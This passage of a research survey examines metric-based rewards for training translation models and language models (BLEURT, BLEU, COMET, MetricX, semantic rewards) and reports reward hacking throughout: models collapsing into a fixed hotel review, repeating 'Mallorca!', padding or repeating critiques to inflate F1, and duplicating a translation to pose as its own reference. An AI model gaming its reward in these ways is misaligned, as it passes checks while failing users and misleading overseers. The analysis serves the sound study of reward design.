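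Training on BLEURT ruined translation from English into German and Chinese and halved the BLEU score for English into Finnish, but it did much less damage to translation into English. Shu and colleagues had tested only translation into English, with a different version of BLEURT, so their milder results fit this pattern. Training on BARTScore failed in every direction except Finnish into English.

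### Hotel reviews and "Mallorca!"

In the English–German run, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to write a German hotel review praising the excellent location and obliging staff, which twice uses the non-existent word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). It gave this exact text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386.

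Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. BLEURT gave the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." If the collapsed model's outputs averaged about 0.85, the 15% rise implies its original translations averaged about 0.74. The model could therefore score higher by ignoring the source than by translating it.

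Training on BARTScore produced cruder universal translations. The German–English model's two most common outputs were both "Mallorca!" repeated over and over, and together they appeared 278 times.

To measure the loss of variety, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the output frequencies. If all 3,003 outputs are different, the entropy is $\log_2 3003$, or 11.55 bits, which is also the value for the reference translations. The value for the model trained on BLEURT was 6.58 bits, the same as for choosing evenly among about 96 sentences.

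### Skewed data and metric design

Yan and colleagues propose two causes. The first is skewed training data. The German–English corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable," so a translation model can easily produce such sentences regardless of the source text. The second is biases in BLEURT's own training data, some of which is synthetic. They suggest that these biases are why BLEURT does not penalize such sentences.

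The hotel reviews probably explain why the model ended up producing this particular text, but not why BLEURT scored it so highly. Yan and colleagues didn't remove the reviews and train again. The German–English model learned from the same corpus, but BLEURT training barely harmed it. The English–Chinese model collapsed after training on a different corpus. BLEURT may be less reliable for languages other than English, but the study didn't test this.

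The other proposed cause is the metric's design. BARTScore measures how easily BART can generate a text, and repetition is easy to generate because each new word becomes predictable. Yan and colleagues also tried a version that measures only the probability of the reference given the output. With this version, the model learned universal suffixes, which it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. The fault changed when the formula did, which is good evidence that BARTScore's design matters. But they tested no other metric of this type, and the Finnish–English model did not collapse.

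BLEURT's failure is harder to explain by its design. COMET and UniTE are also regressions on human ratings, and neither produced a collapse. Access to the source text can't explain the difference, since one version of UniTE doesn't use it. BLEU is more clearly protected against universal translations, because a fixed text can't share many words with thousands of different references. The hotel review shares no words with "123", so its BLEU is zero.

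### Why the warm start did not prevent collapse

All of these models were pretrained before score-based training, but the loss had no cross-entropy or KL penalty to keep them near that starting point. Pretraining may even have made the hotel review possible, since a model starting from random parameters would be very unlikely to produce two long German sentences.

Keeping the second phase short did not prevent the collapse either. In English–German, BLEURT peaked after 5,750 steps, compared with 163,000 steps of cross-entropy training. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE all improved early in this phase, so stopping sooner would have avoided the collapse. But BLEURT was still rising when translation failed, so using it to decide when to stop would have meant keeping the model that wrote hotel reviews.

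### Mixing in cross-entropy and combining metrics

Yan and colleagues tested two remedies on English–German. The first was to add cross-entropy to the loss, as Wieting and colleagues had done with SimiLe. Increasing the weight of cross-entropy reduced the damage to other metrics. The best results came with a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics improved. The second remedy was to stop pure BLEURT training before the collapse, which produced larger gains on the learned metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

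The other remedy was to combine BLEURT with a second metric. Adding either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse and restored the entropy to 11.55 bits. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5% and kept BLEU roughly stable. Training on COMET alone had raised COMET by 13.4% and UniTE by 10% to 11%, but lowered BLEU by 4.2 points.

Combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, although both metrics score whole sentences. Yan and colleagues had expected combinations to work by adding information about individual words, as BERTScore does. A simpler explanation is that the hotel review scores very badly on COMET, so it no longer gets a high reward. A second metric can therefore help without being more detailed than the first, as long as it has different faults.

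COMET also has faults. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly swaps words in candidate translations, recombines the candidates and keeps the high scorers. They used 150 Czech sentences and checked the results with another metric, UniTE. The search raised the COMET score while lowering the UniTE score for 38% of the sentences, and for 95% with a version of COMET that doesn't use a reference. That version scored "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier" above the correct "Model was killed by chef."

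These percentages count changes as small as 0.001 on each metric. The search could also insert any word from an English word list, so it found sentences that a trained translator would rarely produce. Still, the results show that COMET isn't safe to optimise without limit, even though it held up in the training experiments.

Jon and Bojar also searched for better translations using the sum of BLEU and both versions of COMET. UniTE scores rose for 62% of sentences and fell for 35%, compared with the translation model's first choice. Combining metrics reduced the problem but did not remove it.

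### Checking with a metric not used in training

The collapse was easy to see because Yan and colleagues tracked all the metrics during every run. In English–German, even BERTScore fell below zero, although it usually rises and falls with BLEURT and both are built on BERT. But a second metric would not always have revealed the problem, since BARTScore rose by 2.4% when the English–Chinese model collapsed under BLEURT training. BLEU is good at detecting failures this severe because competent translations of thousands of sentences will always share many words with the references. A fall of a few BLEU points is harder to interpret, as the Japanese votes show.

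Checking with several learned metrics can miss milder gaming. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) studied this without any training in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text, then used a metric to choose one, either by scoring each translation directly or by comparing it with the others as if they were references. Human raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

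Selecting translations with a single learned metric generally did not beat greedy decoding, even when scores on other learned metrics improved. Selecting with MetricX-QE, which needs no reference, raised the average score on XCOMET-XXL, a metric from the COMET family, from 82.3 to 84.4, but the raters found these translations worse than the greedy ones. Sentence-level BLEU, which is based on word matching, fell from 26.4 to 17.6, so in this case it was at least consistent with the raters' judgment.

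One of the errors shows that two metrics can share a fault. In the Chinese sentence, a seller has not yet shipped an item and can send it in the afternoon. Selecting a translation with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced one in which the item was not in stock, and both metrics scored it above the accurate greedy translation. Two other learned metrics scored it lower.

The raters did find an improvement when Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates on several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. The best combination included both learned and word-matching metrics, and it beat greedy decoding by a statistically significant margin. This is stronger support for combining metrics than the results of Yan and colleagues, who had no human ratings. But choosing among 128 outputs is a much weaker form of optimisation than training.

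Using many metrics can also give misleading results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual translation competition whose organisers ranked most systems by five automatic metrics, including two large language model judges. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair, but human evaluators placed it considerably lower. The organisers note that some entrants had used one of the judging methods as a reward but don't name those entrants, so it is uncertain why this system scored highly.

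### Whether semantic metrics reduced gaming

The collapses are relevant to Gehrmann's claim, mentioned earlier, that metrics based on meaning reduced gaming. He reasons that models no longer produced relevant words without fluent context. The fragments about Jenson Button fit that description, and a metric that recognises fluent sentences should score them lower. But the studies he cites for the claim date from 2018 and 2019, before anyone had trained translation models on BLEURT. He then cites the 2021 study to give BLEURT as an example of a metric that researchers validated and later tested as a reward.

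Training on ROUGE at least produced summaries that used words from the reference, whereas the hotel review had nothing to do with the source or the reference. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a 2018 survey, had warned that learned metrics might be easier to fool than BLEU because they have many more parameters. Parameter count alone can't explain which metrics failed, since COMET and UniTE are also large networks, but the survey was right that BLEU would be hard to exploit in this way.

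Gehrmann considers a reward model that can't be hacked "likely impossible" and recommends that researchers keep their evaluation metrics separate from their rewards. Liu and colleagues later found faults in MetricX that large language models exploited during translation training.

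## BLEU as a reward for large language models: instructions, code repair and critiques

BLEU is a crude measure of quality, but unlike BLEURT it gives a score near zero to text unrelated to the reference. In 2025, Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU as a reward, this time to train large language models to follow general instructions, such as requests to write a headline or answer a factual question. This looks harder than translation, because two good answers to such a request may share very few word sequences. Their method, BLEUBERI, still raised benchmark scores almost as much as training with a reward model based on human preferences. Other researchers have since rewarded similarity to a reference when training models to repair software and to criticise other models' answers.

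### How often BLEU agrees with users

Chang and colleagues first checked whether BLEU could serve as a proxy for human preference. They took 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers to the same request. They had language models write reference answers, then counted how often users had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Agreement with users |
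|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the larger reward model, 77.6% in its results section (used in the table) and 75.6% in its introduction. BLEU therefore trails it by 3.4 or 1.4 points. With 889 comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU is close to the reward models on either figure.

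The references had to be both good and a suitable length. With references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 1.6 times as long as the answers being compared, BLEU agreed with users over 72% of the time. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and BLEU agreed with users less often when it used them. A very long reference makes the brevity penalty severe for both answers, and most of its n-grams appear in neither answer.

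BLEU can detect when an answer matches the reference in both format and facts. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score had a heading for each language and the correct figure of 6.1 billion, as the reference did. The other answer gave several contradictory figures.

These results look much better than the 50% to 58% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE on summaries, but the comparisons were probably easier. Chatbot Arena pairs answers from different models, which can differ greatly in quality, whereas the two summaries in each pair came from the same model. Even choosing the longer answer worked better on Chatbot Arena than on the summaries. During training, a reward has to rank several answers from one model, so 74% may overstate how reliable BLEU is as a reward.

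In a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer but don't match as text, and where a solution can share most of its wording with the reference and still get the final number wrong.

### Training on the hardest prompts

Chang and colleagues trained their models on 50,000 English prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public dataset called Tulu 3. Each prompt came with one reference answer. People had written about 45% of these answers, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. The main experiments therefore did not use the five machine-written references that had produced such close agreement with users.

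The starting model answered all 50,000 prompts, and the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU counted as "hard". GRPO training then made one pass over these hard prompts in 1,250 steps, sampling eight answers of up to 512 tokens for each prompt.

The choice of training prompts affected the results. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, reached an average benchmark score of 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts and 40.7 after training on random ones. Training on the easiest prompts gave 33.4, slightly below the model's score of 34.3 before this training. A low BLEU score may identify prompts that the model failed to answer at all. In one published example, the Qwen model, before this training, was asked for headlines about renewable energy and produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean mixed in.

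Qwen models could start GRPO straight after pretraining, but Llama-3.1-8B could not. Chang and colleagues think Llama had seen few or no examples of instructions and answers in pretraining, so they first gave it the usual warm start, one pass of supervised training on the reference answers to all 50,000 prompts. The same training made Qwen's results worse, and Qwen's pretraining seems to have already provided a warm start.

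### Benchmark results

The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of instruction following. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
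| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random-reward row is the control that earlier work on BLEU usually lacked. Random rewards had raised Qwen's mathematics scores by more than 20 points, but here they raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller model's by more than four. Nearly all of the larger model's 10-point gain from BLEU must therefore come from the score itself.

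BLEU also did nearly as well as the reward model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reward model's lead comes almost entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, and the two are within a point of each other on the other three benchmarks. The reward model did no better with the prompts it scored lowest than with prompts selected by BLEU, which might have put it at a disadvantage. With its lowest-scored prompts, the averages were 45.8 for the larger Qwen model and 35.4 for the smaller one.

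The comparison with supervised training is less favourable to the BLEU reward. One pass over 5,000 references takes far fewer updates than GRPO, so Chang and colleagues also ran supervised training for 1,250 steps. With this longer run, supervised training beat the BLEU reward by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and by 3.9 on the smaller one, and about equalled it on Llama. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had seen the same pattern in translation.

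This weakens the practical case for BLEU. Scoring an answer with BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and BLEU needs no human preference data. But supervised training needs no preference data either, and it doesn't have to sample eight answers for every prompt.

### Factual claims and human preferences

The BLEU-trained model did better on factual accuracy. Chang and colleagues measured this with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support. Recall compares the number of supported claims in the answer with a typical number for the dataset. The table covers versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and each cell gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, followed by precision.

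| Question set | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, short factual questions | 45.0 / 57.2 | 60.7 / 56.0 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| LongFact, long answers | 81.6 / 82.6 | 87.0 / 81.6 | 89.0 / 84.9 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 / 48.4 | 50.5 / 45.0 | 54.2 / 49.4 |

BLEU training gave the highest precision on all three sets. This is plausible, since the names, dates and figures in a good reference count as matching n-grams, and additional text that doesn't match lowers the BLEU score. The model trained on the reward model wrote almost twice as much on FreshQA and made more claims, but a smaller share of them were supported.

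However, the F1 gains over the reward model are modest, and the checker makes mistakes. In one published answer, it rejected the claim that Kane Tanaka, a Japanese woman who died in 2022, was the oldest living person in October 2023, then accepted almost the same claim a few lines later. The supervised model in this comparison also appears to be the weaker, one-pass version.

Two of the paper's co-authors compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts. They had not helped set up the comparison and did not know which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good for 67.5% of the prompts, and the other for 52.5%. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that the two models are about equally good.

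These percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. Without the ties, the result slightly favours the reward model. The two co-authors preferred the reward model's answer 39 and 57 times, 96 in total. At least one of them called a tie on 57 of the 120 prompts, so at most 87 of their 240 judgments could be wins for BLEU. A difference of this size is compatible with equal quality, especially as the two co-authors agreed only moderately. But the comparison was small and made by people with a stake in the method, and nobody compared the BLEU-trained model with the supervised ones.

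### Answers that begin with "Certainly!"

After BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%. After training on the reward model, they began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers, respectively, with "Sure!" The untrained Qwen models rarely used either phrase, and neither did any version of Llama.

A sudden verbal habit is often a sign of gaming, like the "stubbornly postponees" in OpenAI's over-optimised summaries. Chang and colleagues argue that the habit of writing "Certainly!" is unlikely to be gaming, because fewer than 1% of the training references contain the word, so using it would rarely increase the reward by matching a reference. They think GRPO amplified a tendency Qwen already had from pretraining.

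There is one way an unmatched word could still raise BLEU. If an answer of length $c$ is shorter than its reference of length $r$, and the number of matches stays fixed, then BLEU is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{c}\, e^{\,1 - r/c},$$

which increases until $c = r$. Padding lowers precision, but it relaxes the brevity penalty by more. With a reference of 150 tokens, adding "Certainly!" (two tokens) to an answer of 100 tokens raises its score by about 1%. With a reference of 100 tokens, it lowers the score by about 2%. The effect is tiny, and any other filler would work equally well, so it doesn't explain why the model settled on this word.

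More likely, "Certainly!" tends to appear in answers that are good for other reasons. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the untrained model sometimes ignores the request, and answers beginning with "Certainly!" usually address it, the opening gains probability along with the useful text that follows. Qwen's tendency to write Python code in mathematics may have grown in the same way. If so, the opening is a by-product that doesn't earn the reward itself or make the answer much worse.

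There was no obvious gaming in other checks either. On the larger Qwen model, training with BLEU produced shorter and less repetitive answers than one pass of supervised training, but longer and more repetitive answers than training with the reward model. On creative writing tasks, where one might expect a single reference to do the most harm, the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the model trained with the reward model and 60.4 for the supervised model.

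### Why BLEU worked this time

Chang and colleagues say their BLEU training succeeded where earlier attempts had struggled because they had stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Their results support some of these reasons more than others.

The strength of the starting model clearly made a difference. BLEU training added 10.3 points to the larger Qwen model but only 3.7 to the smaller one and 3.1 to Llama. The effect of the algorithm is harder to assess, because the experiments did not include an older method such as REINFORCE on the same task.

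As for the references, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources.

| References | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3, partly human-written | 45.3 |
| Five references (Tulu 3 and four models) | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned version | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

A suitable length seems to have mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote the reference. References from a small Llama model worked about as well as those from Claude, while those from Gemini, one of the strongest models on the list, were almost useless for training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the model in training could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty probably lowered the score of even a good answer. Using five references did no better than using one.

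Agreement with people also poorly predicted which reward would train best. The average of BLEU and the reward model's score matched users' choices more often than either did alone, but training on it gave 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone. BERTScore with five references gave 44.2. Asking the model to reason before answering, which helps in mathematics, lowered the BLEU-trained model's score to 38.6.

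A simpler explanation is that the untrained Qwen models often failed to answer the question, and BLEU detects such failures well, as it did for the weak translation models that Shen and colleagues improved in 2015. The experiments don't show whether BLEU would still help a model that already follows instructions, because Chang and colleagues left the developers' tuned versions out of their training runs.

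BLEUBERI's training was also short, stopping after 1,250steps, while the BLEURT-trained translator that collapsed into hotel reviews peaked after 5,750. The larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 with 1,000 prompts and 44.6 with 5,000. The drop could be ordinary variation between runs, or an early sign that further training on BLEU no longer helps. Finding out whether the answers eventually get worse would require a much longer run.

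### Repairing code by similarity to a known patch

Researchers can check the quality of a code repair directly by running the program's tests. But each test needs its own software environment, which has limited earlier training sets to about 10,000 problems. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nemotron-Cascade* how Nvidia avoided the need for these environments by rewarding similarity to a patch (a set of code changes) that a human programmer had written for the same bug.

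Wang, Lee and colleagues gave a patch a reward of 1 if it was identical to the human patch, 0 if it left the code unchanged, and −1 if the program could not parse it. For any other patch, the reward was its similarity to the human patch, which they measured in two ways. For lexical similarity, they compared the text of the two patches. For semantic similarity, they asked a language model with 72 billion parameters whether the patches were equivalent and used the probability it assigned to "yes".

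Lexical similarity doesn't reliably show whether a patch is correct. Suppose a program should accept whole numbers from zero upwards, and the human patch changes "n > 0" to "n >= 0". The patch "n > -1" is equally correct but looks less like the human patch than "n <= 0", which differs by one character and is wrong. In a longer patch, a low score may only show that the model fixed the bug differently.

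They therefore also tried setting every similarity below 0.5 to zero. The table shows how many problems a 14-billion-parameter model fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In one setting the model received the files that needed changing, and in the other it received four files chosen by an automatic search, so it also had to find the bug among them.

| Reward | Correct files given | Files from search |
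|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical, below 0.5 set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic similarity | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic, below 0.5 set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

The cut-off helped slightly when training on lexical similarity but did not help with semantic similarity. Wang, Lee and colleagues conclude that low lexical scores give the model unreliable guidance, while low semantic scores are still informative. This is plausible because GRPO can turn a meaningless difference in score between two poor patches into a full-sized update, and setting both scores to zero removes that difference.

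However, the evidence for the cut-off is weak. Gains of 0.2 and 0.4 points correspond to one or two problems out of 500, although averaging over four attempts at each problem makes the figures steadier. Semantic similarity also outperforms lexical similarity by only 0.4 points with the correct files and 1.1 with files from the search.

The evidence that similarity rewards work at all is better. Every version of the reward raised the share of SWE-bench problems fixed, and SWE-bench runs the repaired programs, so it doesn't share the reward's faults. Some of the larger gain with searched files may come from training on prompts that also included irrelevant files. The experiment had no random-reward control and did not compare similarity with a reward from running the tests.

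For the final models, Wang, Lee and colleagues used semantic similarity without a cut-off. This last stage of training raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 43.1% and an 8-billion-parameter model from 31.6% to 37.2%. They used no KL penalty and did not report gaming at this stage.

### Matching human critiques

Similarity rewards led to clear gaming when the reference was a list of arguments. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained generative reward models, which write critiques of two answers to a prompt and then choose the better one. Developers usually reward such a model for choosing the answer that people preferred. With only two options, the model can often choose correctly even when its critiques are flawed.

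In one example, the model correctly preferred one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but only because that answer was better organised. The model described both as factually correct, while the human critic had rejected the other answer for historical errors. The researchers estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%.

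To discourage lucky guesses, they added a reward for making the same points as a human critic. A language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main arguments from both critiques and matches them. Precision and recall here count shared arguments instead of shared words, and F1 combines them as in BERTScore. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the model chooses the wrong answer} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if it chooses correctly and } F_1 > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if it chooses correctly and } F_1 \le 0.5, \end{cases}$$

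where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the value of a good critique.

They had first tested several measures on 49 critiques that they labelled as sound or flawed. Comparing a critique with the human one worked much better than asking a language model to judge it without that reference. GPT-5 mini was right only 49% of the time without the reference, compared with 86% for F1 on the main arguments. The most accurate measure was recall over every argument, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, which was right on 46 of the 49 critiques.

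When trained on recall, the model learned to write too many criticisms. The reward rose while benchmark results got worse. As with ROUGE, adding more can never lower recall, and each extra criticism might produce a match. The test on 49 critiques did not reveal this problem because the critiques came from ordinary models, which were not rewarded for adding criticisms.

F1 includes precision, so unmatched criticisms lower it. But after long training, the model exploited another flaw in the reward by repeating the same criticism many times. Its responses became extremely long, and it chose the better answer less often even though the reward for critiques rose.

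Wang, Wang and colleagues don't explain how the repetition raised the reward, but it could have done so by inflating the count of matching points. Suppose the human makes two points, and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, too low for the extra reward. If the model writes the matching point four times, along with the other three points, and GPT-5 mini counts every copy, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53, just above the threshold. BLEU's clipping rule is meant to prevent this kind of double counting. The runs also used a second network to predict the reward for examples without a human critique, so the repetition may have exploited that network instead.

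Their remedy was to have the language model that compares the critiques check for repeated arguments first. With this check, the critique reward improved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven test sets. The paper reports an average of 64.8%, compared with 61.6% without the critique reward. However, the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

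## Meaning-based rewards for low-resource translation, 2026

A low-resource language has little text available for training. Its reference translations often come from a single narrow domain, and a model that learns to imitate them token by token can lose existing abilities. A reward based on meaning accepts any wording that conveys the right content, so several groups tried such rewards in 2025 and 2026. Like SimiLe, which needed a length penalty, these rewards needed additional checks, especially on which language the model was writing.

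### Teaching Tibetan to a language model

Ziyin Zhang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two Tibetan tasks. The first was translating between Tibetan and Chinese, with about 95,000 sentence pairs, many of which describe images. The second was writing headlines for Tibetan news articles, with about 16,000 examples.

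They began with two epochs of supervised training on 5,000 examples. This warm start only had to get the model to write usable text in the right script. They then ran one epoch of GRPO on the remaining data, sampling eight outputs per input.

The reward compares each output with the reference, using a sentence-embedding network that the group had trained on Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs. If $s$ is the cosine of the two embeddings, the similarity reward is

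$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau, \end{cases}$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is roughly the similarity that the model reaches after the warm start. Translations averaged 0.56 at that point. With $\tau = 0.56$, cosines of 0.30 and 0.50 both earn 0, and a cosine of 0.78 earns 0.5.

The threshold gives poor outputs the same score, as did the cut-off that Nvidia's researchers tried for code patches. Ziyin Zhang and colleagues report no run without the threshold, so its effect here is unknown.

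### The script check

The embedding network learned to give a Chinese sentence and its Tibetan translation similar vectors. This training did little to make it distinguish a Tibetan word from its Chinese equivalent. A model that hasn't learned the Tibetan word for "glacier" could therefore use the Chinese word in a Tibetan headline with almost no drop in its similarity score.

Chinese and Tibetan characters occupy separate ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a simple rule can detect a mixture. The full reward is

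$$R = 1.5\, R_{\text{sim}} + 1.0\, R_{\text{lang}},$$

where $R_{\text{lang}}$ is 1 for text that stays in the target language and 0 for mixed text. The paper calls this a hard constraint, but a large enough gain in similarity can outweigh it. With a threshold of 0.56, a mixed output with a cosine of 0.95 earns 1.33, and an unmixed output with a cosine of 0.60 earns only 1.14.

The group compared several rewards on the translation task, measuring the average similarity to the references after training.

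| Reward | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| None, warm start only | 0.559 |
| Embedding and script check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and script check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding and script check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding, no script check | 0.231 |

Removing the check from the three-part reward cut similarity from 0.618 to 0.231, and the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The group did not test removing the check from the reward they recommend, which contains no BLEU.

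The low similarity is also hard to explain as gaming. If mixed text had exploited the embedding network, similarity should have risen, but it fell far below its level after the warm start. Assuming the same network measured it, the model got worse on part of its own reward, which looks more like unstable training than a successful exploit. The comparison also does not show that BLEU made the translations worse, because it relies on similarity, which the embedding reward trains the model to increase.

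No run used GRPO without the warm start, and evidence from other translation work is mixed. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason before translating between languages it could already handle. Leaving out the supervised stage shortened the reasoning from about 300 tokens to 62 but lowered average translation quality by less than a point.

*Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a translator to look up idioms and background facts, using COMET and a language model judge as the reward. The warm start on supervised examples mattered more here. Without it, the translator could learn never to look anything up, because its first search queries were too poor to earn a reward. Tibetan is probably closer to this case, since a model that can barely write the language would produce few outputs above the threshold.

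### Less forgetting, lower scores

Ziyin Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on all the data with ordinary supervised learning. They tested both models on CMRC, a Chinese reading-comprehension benchmark, to see how much general ability each had kept. GPT-5.2 compared their outputs with the models' names hidden.

| Task and measure | Warm start only | Semantic reward | Supervised, all data |
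|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 39.5 | 45.2 | 60.1 |
| Translation, similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Translation, preferred by GPT-5.2 | | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| CMRC after translation training | | 46.97 | 41.82 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 22.0 | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| Headlines, similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Headlines, preferred by GPT-5.2 | | 51.2% | 35.1% |
| CMRC after headline training | | 45.10 | 44.20 |

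Supervised training scored higher than the semantic reward on every task metric, including the similarity score that the reward was meant to raise. In translation, GPT-5.2 also preferred the supervised model's output. The evidence for the semantic reward is therefore limited to the generated headlines and what the model retained.

The headline result is plausible, because many different headlines can suit one article. If GPT-5.2 judged all 621 test articles, a lead of 16 points is too large to be due to chance. But no people took part in the judging, and the paper doesn't test how well GPT-5.2 judges Tibetan.

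After translation training, the semantic-reward model scored 5.15 points higher on CMRC than the supervised one. The reward may not account for the whole difference, because supervised training ran for three epochs at a learning rate 40 times that of GRPO, and a gentler supervised run might also have caused less forgetting. With the smaller headline dataset, the gap shrank to 0.90 points.

The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its claim of near-zero forgetting. The comparison gives no CMRC score for the original Qwen model. Both trained models predicted the text of the CMRC passages less well than the original did. Average loss per token rose from 2.61 to 2.85 with the semantic reward and to 3.25 with supervised training. The semantic-reward model's average KL divergence from the original on these passages was 0.041, practically the same as the supervised model's 0.040, so a smaller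 average change can't explain the difference in loss. Its largest changes were somewhat smaller than the supervised model's.

Ziyin Zhang and colleagues looked for broader benefits by training both translation models on 1,000 headlines. The semantic-reward model reached a higher similarity (0.569 against 0.546), but the models' ROUGE-L scores were almost equal. Adding a length constraint to the translation reward didn't improve the output and lowered the CMRC score by about 2 points.

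### Translation without references

For many language pairs, even a few thousand translated sentences are hard to find. Liu and colleagues therefore developed WALAR, which needs only untranslated text. They trained on 254,000 news sentences covering 1,016 translation directions.

WALAR's reward builds on MetricX, which can judge a translation with a reference or from the source text alone. WALAR uses no reference, so its reward is not a similarity score. MetricX predicts how serious the errors are, on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors.

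Comparing a translation only with the source, rather than with a reference, changes what a model can exploit. A reference is in the target language, so a copy of the source usually shares few words with it and gets a low BLEU score. But the copy preserves the source's meaning perfectly. Liu and colleagues report that a metric that compares meaning with the source gives an exact copy a perfect score and only slightly penalizes several other serious faults.

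| Requested translation | Actual output | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | English paraphrase | −0.66 |
| English to Chinese | Japanese translation | −3.59 |
| English to Chinese | Chinese with invented details | −3.70 |
| English to Spanish | Portuguese translation | −1.85 |
| English to Spanish | Spanish with added medical information | −3.11 |
| French to German | Italian translation | −0.35 |

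The English–Chinese source is about the founder of Ring, who started the doorbell company because he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage. In the Chinese output with invented details, the company's main business was using doorbells to attract customers. The penalties are small on a 25-point scale, but the paper gives no MetricX scores for correct translations of these sentences, so the examples don't show that MetricX ranks the faulty outputs higher.

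A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to exploit MetricX by writing its translation, adding a label meaning "Chinese translation", and then writing the same translation again. MetricX takes the source, the translation and an optional reference as one continuous text, so the second copy could pass for a reference that the first copy matched exactly. The model did this in all of its outputs, while larger models did not do it.

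### Language and word-alignment terms

WALAR adds two terms to block these failures. For a source $x$ and an output $y$, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \mathrm{MetricX}(x, y) + 20\, F_1(x, y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

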